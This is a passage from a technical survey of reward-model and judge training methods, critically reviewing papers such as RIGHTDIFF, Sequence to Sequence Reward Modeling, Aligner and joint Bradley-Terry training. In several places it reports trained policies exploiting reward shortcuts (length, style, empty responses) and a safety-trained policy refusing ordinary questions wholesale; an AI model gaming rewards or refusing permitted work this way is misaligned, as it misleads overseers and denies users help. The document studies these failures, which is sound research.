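A reward for the verdict alone also doesn't depend on the judge's reasoning. If A beats C in the ice example, a judge that picks A earns the full reward whether its stated reason is that A names the right cause or that A is longer.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict without matching evidence. Their judge lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, and then decides. To get reference lists, they had a large language model annotate about 109,000 preference pairs and kept the annotations whose verdict matched the label. After supervised training of an 8-billion-parameter judge on 50,000 of these, the rate was 11.5%. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised it to 21.6%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose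 from 84.2% to 85.4%, but accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, fell from 73.5% to 71.8%.

Their remedy multiplies two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

The reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the second, another language model matches the judge's claims to items in the reference list, each claim to at most one item, and gives each match a score between 0 and 1. The second score is the sum of these match scores divided by the number of reference items. For example, if the list has three items and the judge's claims match two of them with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the reward is 0.5 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong.

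The reward counts only as many claims as there are reference items, so listing dozens of differences doesn't raise the reward. Without this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them also did worse, because the judge could then get some reward for sensible remarks that led to the wrong verdict.

With the full reward, right verdicts without matching evidence fell to 5.1%, and accuracy rose to 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. The fall is unsurprising because the measure resembles the reward. The gain on RM-Bench is stronger evidence because that benchmark checks only verdicts. However, the method depends on reference lists written by a model, so whatever that model consistently misses is also missing from the training signal.

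### Whether the better judge trains the better policy

Judges that reason before they answer are usually more accurate, but accuracy on a fixed test set may not carry over to training a policy. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies with two kinds of judge, one that gave only a verdict and was trained with cross-entropy, and one that reasoned first and was trained with reinforcement learning. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge chose one, and the policy was trained on that choice with the DPO loss.

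The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But training with the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in 7 of 8 settings, according to the larger judge that had supplied the labels. The team hypothesizes that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that fit the training stories but failed on the new stories the policy wrote.

The result needs some caution because the larger judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family and may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When a different model compared the stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too even a split to show a difference. Doing well by the larger judge's standard also didn't mean that the stories were varied. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only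 judge began with the same line.

Among the reasoning judges, too, higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy when it had been trained for 250 steps of reinforcement learning and was 79.2% accurate than when it had been trained for 300 steps and was 82.3% accurate. A developer who picks the most accurate checkpoint may therefore not get the best policy, and the only sure way to find out is to train a policy with each checkpoint.

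## Training the model to rewrite the response

A preference pair shows which response won, and it also contains the winner's full text. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, use that text as the training target. Their reward model reads the prompt and one response of a pair, and learns to write out the chosen response:

$$L = -\ln P(y_c \mid x, y_r) - \ln P(y_c \mid x, y_c)$$

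Both terms are sequence losses. The first trains correction mapping, in which the model reads the rejected response and learns to turn it into the chosen one. The second trains identity mapping, in which the model reads the chosen response and learns to copy it. The method needs only ordinary preference pairs, and each pair yields two training examples.

The input doesn't indicate whether to copy the response or change it. The model has to infer this from the response itself, and in doing so it learns to judge quality.

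B and C from the ice example can serve as the pair, with each word counted as one token. When the model reads C, "Because ice is colder than water", it has to write B, "Because ice is less dense than water". If it gives "less" a probability of 0.3 and each of the other six words 0.9, the loss is 1.20 for "less" and 0.63 for the rest, or 1.84 in total. When the model reads B, it has to copy it. If it gives "less" a probability of 0.8 and each of the other words 0.95, that adds 0.53, so the pair's loss is 2.37.

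No term in this loss lowers the probability of the rejected text. "Colder" loses probability only because it competes with "less" for the same position. If the model gives "colder" a probability of 0.6, the gradient on its logit is +0.6, so training lowers that logit. But if a rejected response of a hundred words differs from the chosen one at the first word, training never pushes down the remaining words, because every later prediction is conditioned on the chosen text. The DPO loss, by contrast, includes every token of the rejected response.

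### A classifier inside the rewriter

Suppose that, based on the information available to the model, a response has a 40% chance of being the chosen one in its pair. The target is a copy of the response 40% of the time, so the loss is lowest when the model copies the whole response with a probability of 0.4. A classifier trained on split pairs would learn the same probability. The sequence loss therefore trains that classifier too, and it has the same weakness, because the probability depends on which other responses the data pair with this one.

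The model spreads this judgement over many tokens, but most of it falls on the first few, and after them the model mostly copies. Suppose the target has a 0.4 chance of being a copy of the response, and that when the response is the rejected one, the chosen response starts with the same word one time in ten. The target then starts with that word with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If the output begins with that word, the chance that the target is a copy rises to 0.4/0.46 = 0.87.

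The judgement is a small part of the loss, as it is with written critiques. Most of the loss comes from the wording of the chosen response.

### From a rewrite to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs numbers, so Zhou and colleagues compare the policy's response with what the reward model would write:

1. The reward model reads the prompt and the response and starts writing its own version.
2. Every token of the response earns +1 until the two texts first disagree.
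3. The token at the first disagreement earns −1. From here on, the reward model continues from the response's own words instead of its own.
4. Each later token earns −1 if it differs from the reward model's next token and 0 if it matches.

Suppose the policy answers "Ice floats because it has a higher density", and the reward model disagrees at the fifth and seventh tokens:

| Response | Ice | floats | because | it | has | a | higher | density |
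|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's next token | Ice | floats | because | it | is | a | lower | density |
| Reward | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The rewards add up to +2. In general, if the first disagreement is at token $j$ and there are $M$ disagreements, the sum is $(j-1) - M$. Matches after the first disagreement get no reward because the team thinks making them more probable doesn't help move the policy from the rejected text towards the chosen one.

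The reward model doesn't have to generate anything if it always picks its most probable token. Its rewrite matches the response up to the first disagreement, so a developer can give it the prompt followed by two copies of the response and get every prediction in one pass. The model has to read the response twice, while a scalar reward model reads it once.

### Paraphrases and length

In the example, "has" lowers the score as much as "higher" does, although only "higher" is an error. The correct answer "Ice floats because it has a lower density" scores 4 − 1 = 3 if the reward model would still have written "is" in place of "has". The wrong answer "Ice floats because it is colder than water" matches the reward model's first five tokens. If "colder" is the only mismatch, it scores 4, which is more than the correct answer.

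The reward model has the response in its input, though, so it doesn't compare the response with one fixed text. The identity mapping trains it to copy good responses, and if it copies a correct paraphrase, all eight tokens earn +1. How paraphrases score therefore depends on how reliably the model copies good responses it has never seen, and the team reports no test of that.

Comparing only the most probable tokens also discards the model's confidence. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.45 and "has" 0.40, "has" gets the same −1 as a word with zero probability. Scores can also be too high. A response with a 40% chance of being the chosen one gets +1 for its first word if no other first word reaches 0.46, and after that the model predicts a copy. A response that probably lost its comparison can therefore get +1 for every word. Faults late in a response are probably the easiest to miss,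 because the two responses in these pairs are separate attempts at an answer and tend to differ from early on.

The position of a disagreement affects the sum more than its seriousness does. In a 100-token response, a single mismatch gives a sum of −1 if it is at the first token and 98 if it is at the last.

Length can raise or lower a response's score. If the reward model copies a response completely, the sum equals the number of tokens, so a good answer of 100 tokens scores five times as much as a good answer of 20. After the first disagreement, each further token can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged, so stopping there scores at least as well as continuing. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger in practice.

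### Win rates

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on three tasks. The first was answering questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, many of them about doing harm, with pairs of answers that people labeled for safety. The second was summarizing conversations from DialogSum, with pairs of summaries labeled by GPT-4. The third was summarizing Reddit posts from TL;DR, with pairs of summaries labeled by people. The baseline was PPO with a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

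The team trained one policy on the token rewards and another on their sum, given once per response. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 8 responses and fine-tuned the policy on those responses, without reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the sequence-to-sequence reward model to the one trained with the scalar reward model.

| | Safety, 2B | Safety, 7B | DialogSum, 2B | DialogSum, 7B | TL;DR, 2B | TL;DR, 7B | Average |
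|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, token rewards | 87.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 67.9% | 72.1% | 76.9% |
| PPO, summed reward | 74.1% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Best of 8 | 55.9% | 55.8% | 78.2% | 80.1% | 68.9% | 66.7% | 67.6% |

The paper's main result is the 76.9% in the first row. Most of the gain remains when the policy gets one summed reward per response. Token rewards add 3.4 points on average, mostly from the safety task with the 2B model. They add an average of 1.3 points in the other five settings. The policy trained on token rewards beat DPO in 71% of comparisons on average.

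The paper prints what looks like a margin of error after each win rate, such as 87.7% ± 10.8%. Nearly all of these figures equal $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. This is the variance of a single win-or-lose outcome and doesn't measure the uncertainty in the win rate. With about 500 test prompts, as in DialogSum, the standard error from sampling alone is about 2 percentage points. The wins over ordinary PPO are far too large to be chance, but most of the differences between token rewards and summed rewards could be. The variation between training runs is unknown.

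The best-of-8 row is the most direct evidence about the scores, because there the reward model only picks one of eight responses. It picked clearly better summaries than the scalar model did, but only slightly better answers on the safety task.

### Blanket refusal

A policy trained for safety can learn to refuse everything. To check for this, the team used MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, and an existing reward model for helpfulness, whose score they call utility. The last column shows how often GPT-4 judged the policy's answers safer than the starting model's.

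| Policy | Utility | MT-Bench | Safety wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, start | −3.45 | 5.59 | |
| 2B, ordinary PPO | −9.57 | 5.09 | 59% |
| 2B, summed reward | −9.16 | 5.45 | 71% |
| 2B, token rewards | −4.14 | 5.52 | 88% |
| 7B, start | −2.65 | 5.81 | |
| 7B, ordinary PPO | −12.23 | 5.23 | 60% |
| 7B, summed reward | −8.22 | 5.49 | 64% |
| 7B, token rewards | −4.03 | 5.51 | 81% |

Ordinary PPO lost a great deal of utility. The standard deviation of its scores also fell, from 3.20 to 0.79 for the 2B model, as we would expect from a policy that gives nearly the same refusal to every question. In one of the team's examples, a user asks how to give someone food poisoning, and the ordinary PPO policy replies that the statement is offensive and discriminatory. The policy trained on token rewards explains how food becomes contaminated and what the symptoms are, though it opens with the false claim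 that nobody can cause food poisoning intentionally.

With the summed reward, the 2B policy lost almost as much utility as with ordinary PPO. Changing the loss and the readout was therefore not enough to prevent the collapse without token rewards. This is puzzling at first, because the summed reward and the token rewards give the policy the same total to maximise if later rewards aren't discounted.

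The likely explanation is how PPO assigns credit. It passes each reward back to earlier tokens with a weight that shrinks at every step. With a typical factor of 0.95 per token, a reward at the end of a 100-token response reaches the first token with a weight of 0.006. *Text2Grad* (2025), a method that turns written critiques into token rewards, uses the same factor to calculate that a reward given 20 tokens before the end counts about 2.8 times as much for earlier tokens as one given at the end. The paper calls this nearly three times more effective, which overstates the benefit because PPO also trains a second network to predict later rewards, and this recovers some of the lost credit. The calculation still shows how two policies with the same objective can learn different things.

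The safety win rates also depend on the judging criteria. The team asked GPT-4 to pick the response that was less harmful and gave more information about safety. A refusal does well on the first criterion but badly on the second, so part of the ordinary policy's low win rate may reflect a difference between these criteria and the labels the policy was trained on. The utility scores don't have this problem and show the same collapse.

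### Longer summaries

In the DialogSum pairs, the chosen summary was the longer one 61% of the time. Using only which summary was longer, a scalar reward model could lower the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.693 to 0.669. The sequence loss offers less of a shortcut, because the length difference mainly helps the model predict where the text ends.

| Policy | Length, 2B | Wins, 2B | Length, 7B | Wins, 7B |
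|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 147.33 | | 146.69 | |
| Ordinary PPO | 162.17 | 61% | 164.10 | 54% |
| Summed reward | 145.34 | 80% | 144.21 | 78% |
| Token rewards | 149.16 | 83% | 145.03 | 81% |

Ordinary PPO made the summaries 10 to 12% longer, while the sequence-to-sequence reward model left their length almost unchanged. (For the 7B model under ordinary PPO, the paper reports an increase of 27.31, but the lengths it reports differ by 17.41.) The extra point for each copied token evidently didn't lengthen the summaries here. But summaries are meant to be short, and the incentive might have more effect on open-ended answers.

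Each win is against the starting model. The team told GPT-4 to choose the more concise summary when two were similarly accurate, so ordinary PPO would have lost some comparisons because its summaries were longer. Length and win rate are therefore not independent evidence.

### New prompts and missing rewards

To test performance on unfamiliar prompts, Zhou and colleagues trained the reward models on TL;DR and then ran PPO on news articles from the XSum dataset. Models trained with token rewards beat the starting model in 75.2% of comparisons at the 2B size and 74.2% at 7B, compared with 56.7% and 61.6% for ordinary PPO. In direct comparison, they beat models trained with ordinary PPO 71.9% of the time at 2B and 68.3% at 7B.

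On TL;DR itself, that average was 70.0%, so the method kept its lead on new prompts but didn't extend it. This doesn't show that the method is more robust. Showing that would require comparing each policy's gain over the starting model on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and the team reports that gain only for the unfamiliar ones.

They also tried training without the positive rewards, and the policy produced an empty response in 68.5% of cases with Gemma-2B and 86% with Llama2-7B. The team suggests that writing nothing is easier than writing the right tokens. It is also the best policy under that reward, because no response can score above zero and an empty one has no tokens to penalize.

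Leaving out the negative rewards hurt performance less. Policies trained only on positive rewards beat the starting model in 69% and 77% of comparisons at the two model sizes, compared with 74% and 83% for policies trained on both positive and negative rewards.

### What caused the gains

The token-reward version differs from ordinary PPO in its training loss, how it computes rewards and how many tokens receive one. Summing the rewards removes the third difference, but the other two remain, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement comes from the sequence loss. One way to find out would be to keep the trained rewriter and replace the +1 and −1 with the probability that it copies the response.

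The paper also lacks a more basic test, which would score both responses in each held-out pair with each reward model and count how often the chosen one scored higher. The team describes the sequence-to-sequence model as more accurate but infers this from the policies trained with it, and a policy can turn out better for other reasons. Ordinary PPO moved further from the starting model than the other two versions, so some of its lost utility may come from that distance.

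The scalar baseline may also have been weak. The team trained it for three passes over the data, where one is usual, and the DialogSum data had about ten pairs per prompt. Those are the conditions under which Bradley-Terry models tend to overfit. (The pairwise loss printed in the paper would push hardest on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This is presumably a misprint.)

There seems to be no published replication or direct successor as of October 2026. The evidence for this loss is therefore one set of experiments on small models from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4 as the main judge. The results are promising, especially on refusals, but a developer would have to repeat the comparison with a well-tuned scalar model before adopting the method.

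### Using the corrections directly

A model trained to rewrite responses can also correct another language model's answers before users see them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligner*, training the model with the same correction loss. This method doesn't change the other model or require access to its parameters.

Unlike ordinary preference pairs, their training data usually pair an answer with an edited version of it. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised existing answers according to written principles and left acceptable ones unchanged. The team trained the model to copy answers before training it to correct them. This warm-up improved the results, but they found it hard to determine how much copying is best. The same question matters for a reward model, because one that copies too readily gives +1 to everything.

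The 7-billion-parameter editor improved the answers of 11 models. The abstract reports an average gain in helpfulness of 68.9%, while the main text reports 21.9%. The results table shows that the first figure is an average over two dialogue datasets and the second over two safety datasets. The editor also made some good answers worse. On one of the safety datasets, it lowered the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6%.

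*Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time, copying a sentence if it is acceptable and rewriting it if not.

Zhou and colleagues had the sequence-to-sequence reward model correct the starting model's responses, and compared these with responses from a policy trained on its token rewards. GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses in 73 to 82% of comparisons, so by GPT-4's judgments, the reward model is more useful for training a policy than for correcting responses.

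### Rewriting with as few changes as possible

In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had already trained a reward model to rewrite solutions in mathematics and question answering. They gave a stronger model, Claude 2, a wrong solution together with the correct one. Claude 2 found the first wrong step and repaired the solution with as few edits as possible. They trained the reward model to do both with the sequence loss.

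Because the target keeps everything that was right, the reward model should give low probability only to tokens that need to change. The reward uses that probability directly:

$$R_t = \text{clip}\big(P(y_t) - 0.5,\; \alpha,\; \beta\big)$$

The clip function raises values below $\alpha$ to $\alpha$ and lowers values above $\beta$ to $\beta$. For wrong solutions the limits are −0.1 and 0, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets −0.1, one with 0.45 gets −0.05 and one with 0.95 gets 0. The correct steps of a wrong solution are therefore not penalized. For right solutions the limits are 0 and 0.5, so the token with 0.95 gets 0.45.

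This readout keeps some of the confidence that a comparison of top tokens discards. But the method needs a teacher model to write the edits. The reward model also needs the correct solution in its input, even when it scores new responses, so the method can't be used for most questions of taste.

The policy also learned to imitate the corrected solutions, with extra weight on the changed tokens. With a 13-billion-parameter policy, the method averaged 68.6% on question answering and 44.3% on mathematics, against 64.6% and 40.9% for ordinary PPO. The table shows the results of removing parts of the method.

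| Version | ECQA (questions) | ARC (questions) | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 45.1% |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.8% | 64.5% | 58.4% | 44.5% |
| Without reinforcement learning or token-level supervision | 77.9% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 43.8% |
| Without imitation | 74.3% | 61.3% | 7.4% | 20.1% |

Token-level supervision changed each result by less than a point, but removing the imitation of corrected solutions severely hurt math performance. Most of the method's advantage over PPO therefore seems to come from this imitation.

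### Spreading a scalar score over the tokens

Developers can also get token rewards without a new loss by dividing up the score of a scalar reward model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the reward model's attention weights, which show how heavily the model weighted each token when it computed the score. If a response scores 2 and its three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they receive rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

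*SCAR* (2025) objects that attention is only a rough guide to importance, and uses Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over the orders in which the segments could be added. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to a response's first sentence alone, 0.5 to its second alone, 2 to both and 0 to an empty response. The first sentence adds 1 when added first and 1.5 when added second, so its share is 1.25, and the other sentence gets 0.75. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence, and learns the token-level division while training the policy.

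These methods keep the scalar model's total score, including any errors in it. If the model scores long summaries too highly, the token rewards for a long summary add up to an inflated total. The methods would have made a useful control for Zhou and colleagues, since PPO with a redistributed scalar score has token rewards but not the sequence loss. DPO can also supply token rewards, from the log-probability ratio at each token.

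Denser rewards may not add much by themselves. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026), a language model finds a document by writing its identifier token by token. With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, replacing one reward per identifier with token rewards raised the share of first results that were correct from 39.1% to 39.6% on one dataset and from 48.8% to 50.0% on another. These gains are about as large as the difference between summed and token rewards in the summarization experiments.

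### A reviser that knows the result

The later method most similar to the sequence-to-sequence reward model is *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), in which a single model writes and revises answers to mathematics and code problems. Unlike the model of Zhou and colleagues, this one is told whether the first answer was right before revising it. A program checks the answer and adds a sentence to the prompt, which introduces a fresh start if the answer was wrong and a rephrasing if it was right.

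In the first phase, the team collected 6,000 revisions that ended in the correct answer and trained the model on them with the sequence loss. In the second phase, the model writes a new answer, and a frozen copy acts as the reviser. The reviser reads the answer and its result, then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the reviser's by minimising the KL divergence at each position:

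$$L = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\|\; \pi_{\text{reviser}}(\cdot \mid x, y, \text{result}, y_{<t})\big)$$

The log ratio handles paraphrases better than a comparison of top tokens. If the model gives "has" a probability of 0.5 and the reviser gives it 0.4, the log ratio is −0.22. If the reviser gives it 0.001, the log ratio is −6.2. Zhou and colleagues' rule assigns −1 in both cases when "has" isn't the reviser's first choice.

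The table gives averages over eight mathematics and code benchmarks, with the same training questions for every method.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| GRPO, reward for a right answer | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| First phase only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first phase, the sequence loss on revisions. The second phase adds 2.7 and 1.2 points and roughly halves the length of the answers, which the first phase had made very long.

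Qwen3-4B had to learn to revise, even with the result in its prompt. On a set of competition problems, a second attempt raised its accuracy by 1.1 points before training and by 5.0 points after the first phase. Zhou and colleagues' model has a harder task because it must also judge whether the response needs correcting, on questions where no program can check its decision.

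## Training on two losses at once

A preference pair gives a scalar reward model very little to learn from, because its label is only which of two long texts won. A network with billions of parameters can often predict the winner from length, tone or some other shortcut. A second loss makes the same network do another task too, so its hidden states have to carry more than the shortcut. The usual combined objective is

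$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{score}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{second}}$$

Each loss has its own output, and both train the layers underneath.

The effect of the weight $\alpha$ depends on the sizes of the two losses. Suppose a pair has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.371 and its chosen response has a sequence loss of 40. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the sequence loss makes up 99% of the total. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the two contribute about equally. If the developer averages the sequence loss over 40 tokens instead of summing it, it makes up only about 3% of the total at $\alpha = 0.01$.

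Developers can also use two losses in succession, such as regression and then Bradley-Terry. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) studies a related approach, preference-model pre-training before the final fine-tuning.

### Keeping the language-modelling loss

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, labeled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the labels. They also kept training the verifier to write the human solutions, using the ordinary language-modeling loss. They mixed the two kinds of data equally by repeating each human solution 100 times, and added the two losses without weights.

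The verifier's scorer needs only two new parameters. It takes the logit of one token reserved for the purpose, multiplies it by a learned number and adds a second learned number. The other logits are still used to predict text. The verifier trained with both losses did better than one trained only on the labels. The team suggests that learning how solutions are written should make it easier for a model to tell them apart.

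They also compared scoring a solution once, at the end, with scoring it after every token. When every token is scored, all the tokens in a wrong solution have a target of 0, even those before the mistake. If 60% of the solutions that begin with a certain line turn out right, the loss is lowest when the score after that line is 0.6. They used squared error on the labels, and cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Scoring every token is a noisier task and the verifier learned it more slowly, but it eventually outperformed the verifier that scored only the end, which soon overfitted.

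With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the end-only verifier performed about as well as the one that scored every token. Much of the benefit of scoring every token therefore came from reducing overfitting, and the language-modelling loss may work partly in the same way. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also uses a finer signal within the response. It supplements the Bradley-Terry loss with a consistency penalty on partial responses, computed with a language model's next-token probabilities.

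### The effect on unfamiliar data

To stop the new output layer from distorting what the base model learned, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer as well and train it on the chosen responses. Their second loss is

$$L_{\text{second}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln P(y_c \mid x)\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and, by default, $\alpha = 0.01$. For a response with a sequence loss of 40 it comes to 4.02, so for all but very short texts it is nearly $\beta$ times the sequence loss. With a score gap of 0.8, the total for the pair is 0.367 + 0.040 = 0.408. When the team used the plain sequence loss, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 worked better than 0.005 on most tests, as one would expect after dropping a factor of 0.1.

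They derive the loss by training a reward model against an adversarial policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes as much as possible. They assume that the chosen responses have an average reward of zero, which turns the penalty for this policy into a loss on the probability of those responses. The derivation uses the policy implied by the reward model's own scores, but in practice they replace it with a separate output layer that shares only the hidden states, so the derivation suggests the method without proving that it works.

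The experiments are more convincing. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B. The training pairs come from Unified-Feedback, and the models were not trained on the other two datasets. In the "frozen" models, only the new output layers were trained.

| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
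| 8,000 | Bradley-Terry | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Bradley-Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Bradley-Terry | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, the ordinarily trained model did worse than the frozen one on HHH-Alignment, which is consistent with distortion. The two models performed equally well on MT-Bench, so only one of the two unfamiliar datasets supports distortion. Adding the text loss improved results in every column, usually most on HHH-Alignment. Training on 40,000 pairs with the text loss gave better results on unfamiliar data than training on 400,000 pairs without it.

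To see where the gain comes from, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with ordinary pretraining text. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as the full method. With 40,000, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 74.5%, halfway between the plain model's 70.3% and the full method's 78.7%. So preserving general language ability seems to account for about half of that gain, and the rest comes from learning what good responses look like. Adding just any second loss isn't enough, since one that only pushed up the scores of chosen responses didn't help at this size.

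The gains also appear in larger models. On RewardBench, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs rose from 68.2% to 78.3%, and the score of one trained on 400,000 pairs rose from 76.3% to 79.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same base model and training data.

The team then ran PPO with no KL penalty, a severe test because only the reward model restrains the policy. An existing reward model scored the outputs in place of human judges. These scores began to fall early in training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the one trained with the added text loss. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the text-loss reward model by 68% to 27% when the reward models used one base model, and by 73% to 21% when they used the other.

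### A critique and a score

The second loss can also be the sequence loss on a written critique. Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, have the model write a critique $c$ first and then read the score from the hidden state after it. For one pair, an objective of this kind is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,c_c) - r(x,y_r,c_r)\big) - \lambda\big[\ln P(c_c \mid x,y_c) + \ln P(c_r \mid x,y_r)\big]$$

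where $c_c$ and $c_r$ are the critiques of the two responses and $\lambda$ is the weight. Compared with a verdict token, the scalar output keeps a graded score, and the pairwise loss has its own weight instead of being one token among hundreds.

But the critique can still reveal the label, as it does with a verdict token, so it is safer to train the score on critiques the model wrote without seeing the label.

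*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which scores edited images, computes the score from the same hidden state that it uses to generate the critique. The score therefore can't copy the critique's verdict, and the model doesn't have to write anything when it is only scoring. The hidden state has to contain the substance of the critique before the critique is written. GPT-5 wrote the training critiques for 200,000 samples to fit existing scores, which would be riskier in the critique-first design. The critique loss has a weight of 0.7, which isn't comparable to the 0.01 that worked for chosen responses because the two weights multiply different losses.

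Critiques also have to be good to help a reward model. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gives scalar reward models critiques written by other language models as extra input, without adding a second loss. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B scored 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model. The baseline was strange, since it got only 20% of the ordinary chat pairs right, but the difference in accuracy between good and bad critiques is very large.

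### Comparisons and ratings together

A developer with both preference pairs and ratings can train on both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two output layers on one network. One gives a single score and learns from pairs, and the other gives a score for each attribute and learns from ratings:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(w_S \cdot (h_c - h_r)\big) + \sum_k (w_k \cdot h - s_k)^2$$

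Here $h$ is the hidden state of a rated response. The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets, and by default both losses have a weight of 1.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for each output, trained alone and jointly. The ratings came from HelpSteer2 (20,000 responses rated by people) in the rows with 40,000 pairs, and from UltraFeedback (240,000 responses rated by GPT models) in the other rows.

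| Base model and pairs | Single score, alone | Single score, joint | Attributes, alone | Attributes, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

Both outputs improve in every row, but the joint models were also trained on more labels than either of the others. A fairer test is to derive the pairs from the ratings, which adds no new judgements. Zhang and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the attribute outputs improved from 51.3% to 56.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% on UltraFeedback. Extra labels therefore don't explain all of the gain. However, the models trained on ratings alone scored close to chance, which left more room for improvement than a good reward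 model would have.

The abstract's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter one is based on scores of 89.0% and 88.8%. Both models were trained on the same 20,000 rated responses, but the smaller one was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs.

The comparison with the text loss is also closer than it looks from the team's results. With 40,000 pairs, the team reports 77.4% on HHH-Alignment for joint training and 75.1% for the method of Yang and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues had reported 78.7% for the best version of their method in this setting, without using any ratings.

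GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with PPO on the joint model's single score to one trained on a plain Bradley-Terry model's score in 71 to 76% of comparisons. Training with the plain model raised the policy's verbosity and complexity but lowered its helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training with the joint model raised all five. This fits the idea that ratings of several attributes make shortcuts harder to exploit, but the five attributes were measured with a joint model's attribute outputs, which are not a neutral measure.

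### What the proofs assume

The paper also offers a theoretical reason why the two losses should help each other. It starts from the slope of the sigmoid, which is never more than 1/4. If $g$ is the true score, the error in a predicted preference probability is therefore at most a quarter of the error in the score gap:

$$\big|\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \sigma(g_1 - g_2)\big| \le \tfrac14 \big|(r_1 - g_1) - (r_2 - g_2)\big|$$

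The team concludes from this that the average error in the probability is at most $\frac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. This holds if the errors on the two responses are unrelated or tend to go in the same direction, but it can fail when they go in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the true scores were 3.0 and 3.2, and the predicted scores were 3.15 and 3.05. The bound is then 0.053, but the probability is off by 0.075. Replacing the factor $\sqrt2$ with 2 gives a correct bound, $\frac12\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$, though even this doesn't guarantee that the predicted scores put the two responses in the right order.

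A larger gap in the argument is that the bound applies only to the squared error of the output used for the comparison. A low squared error on the attribute ratings therefore doesn't imply that the single score is accurate.

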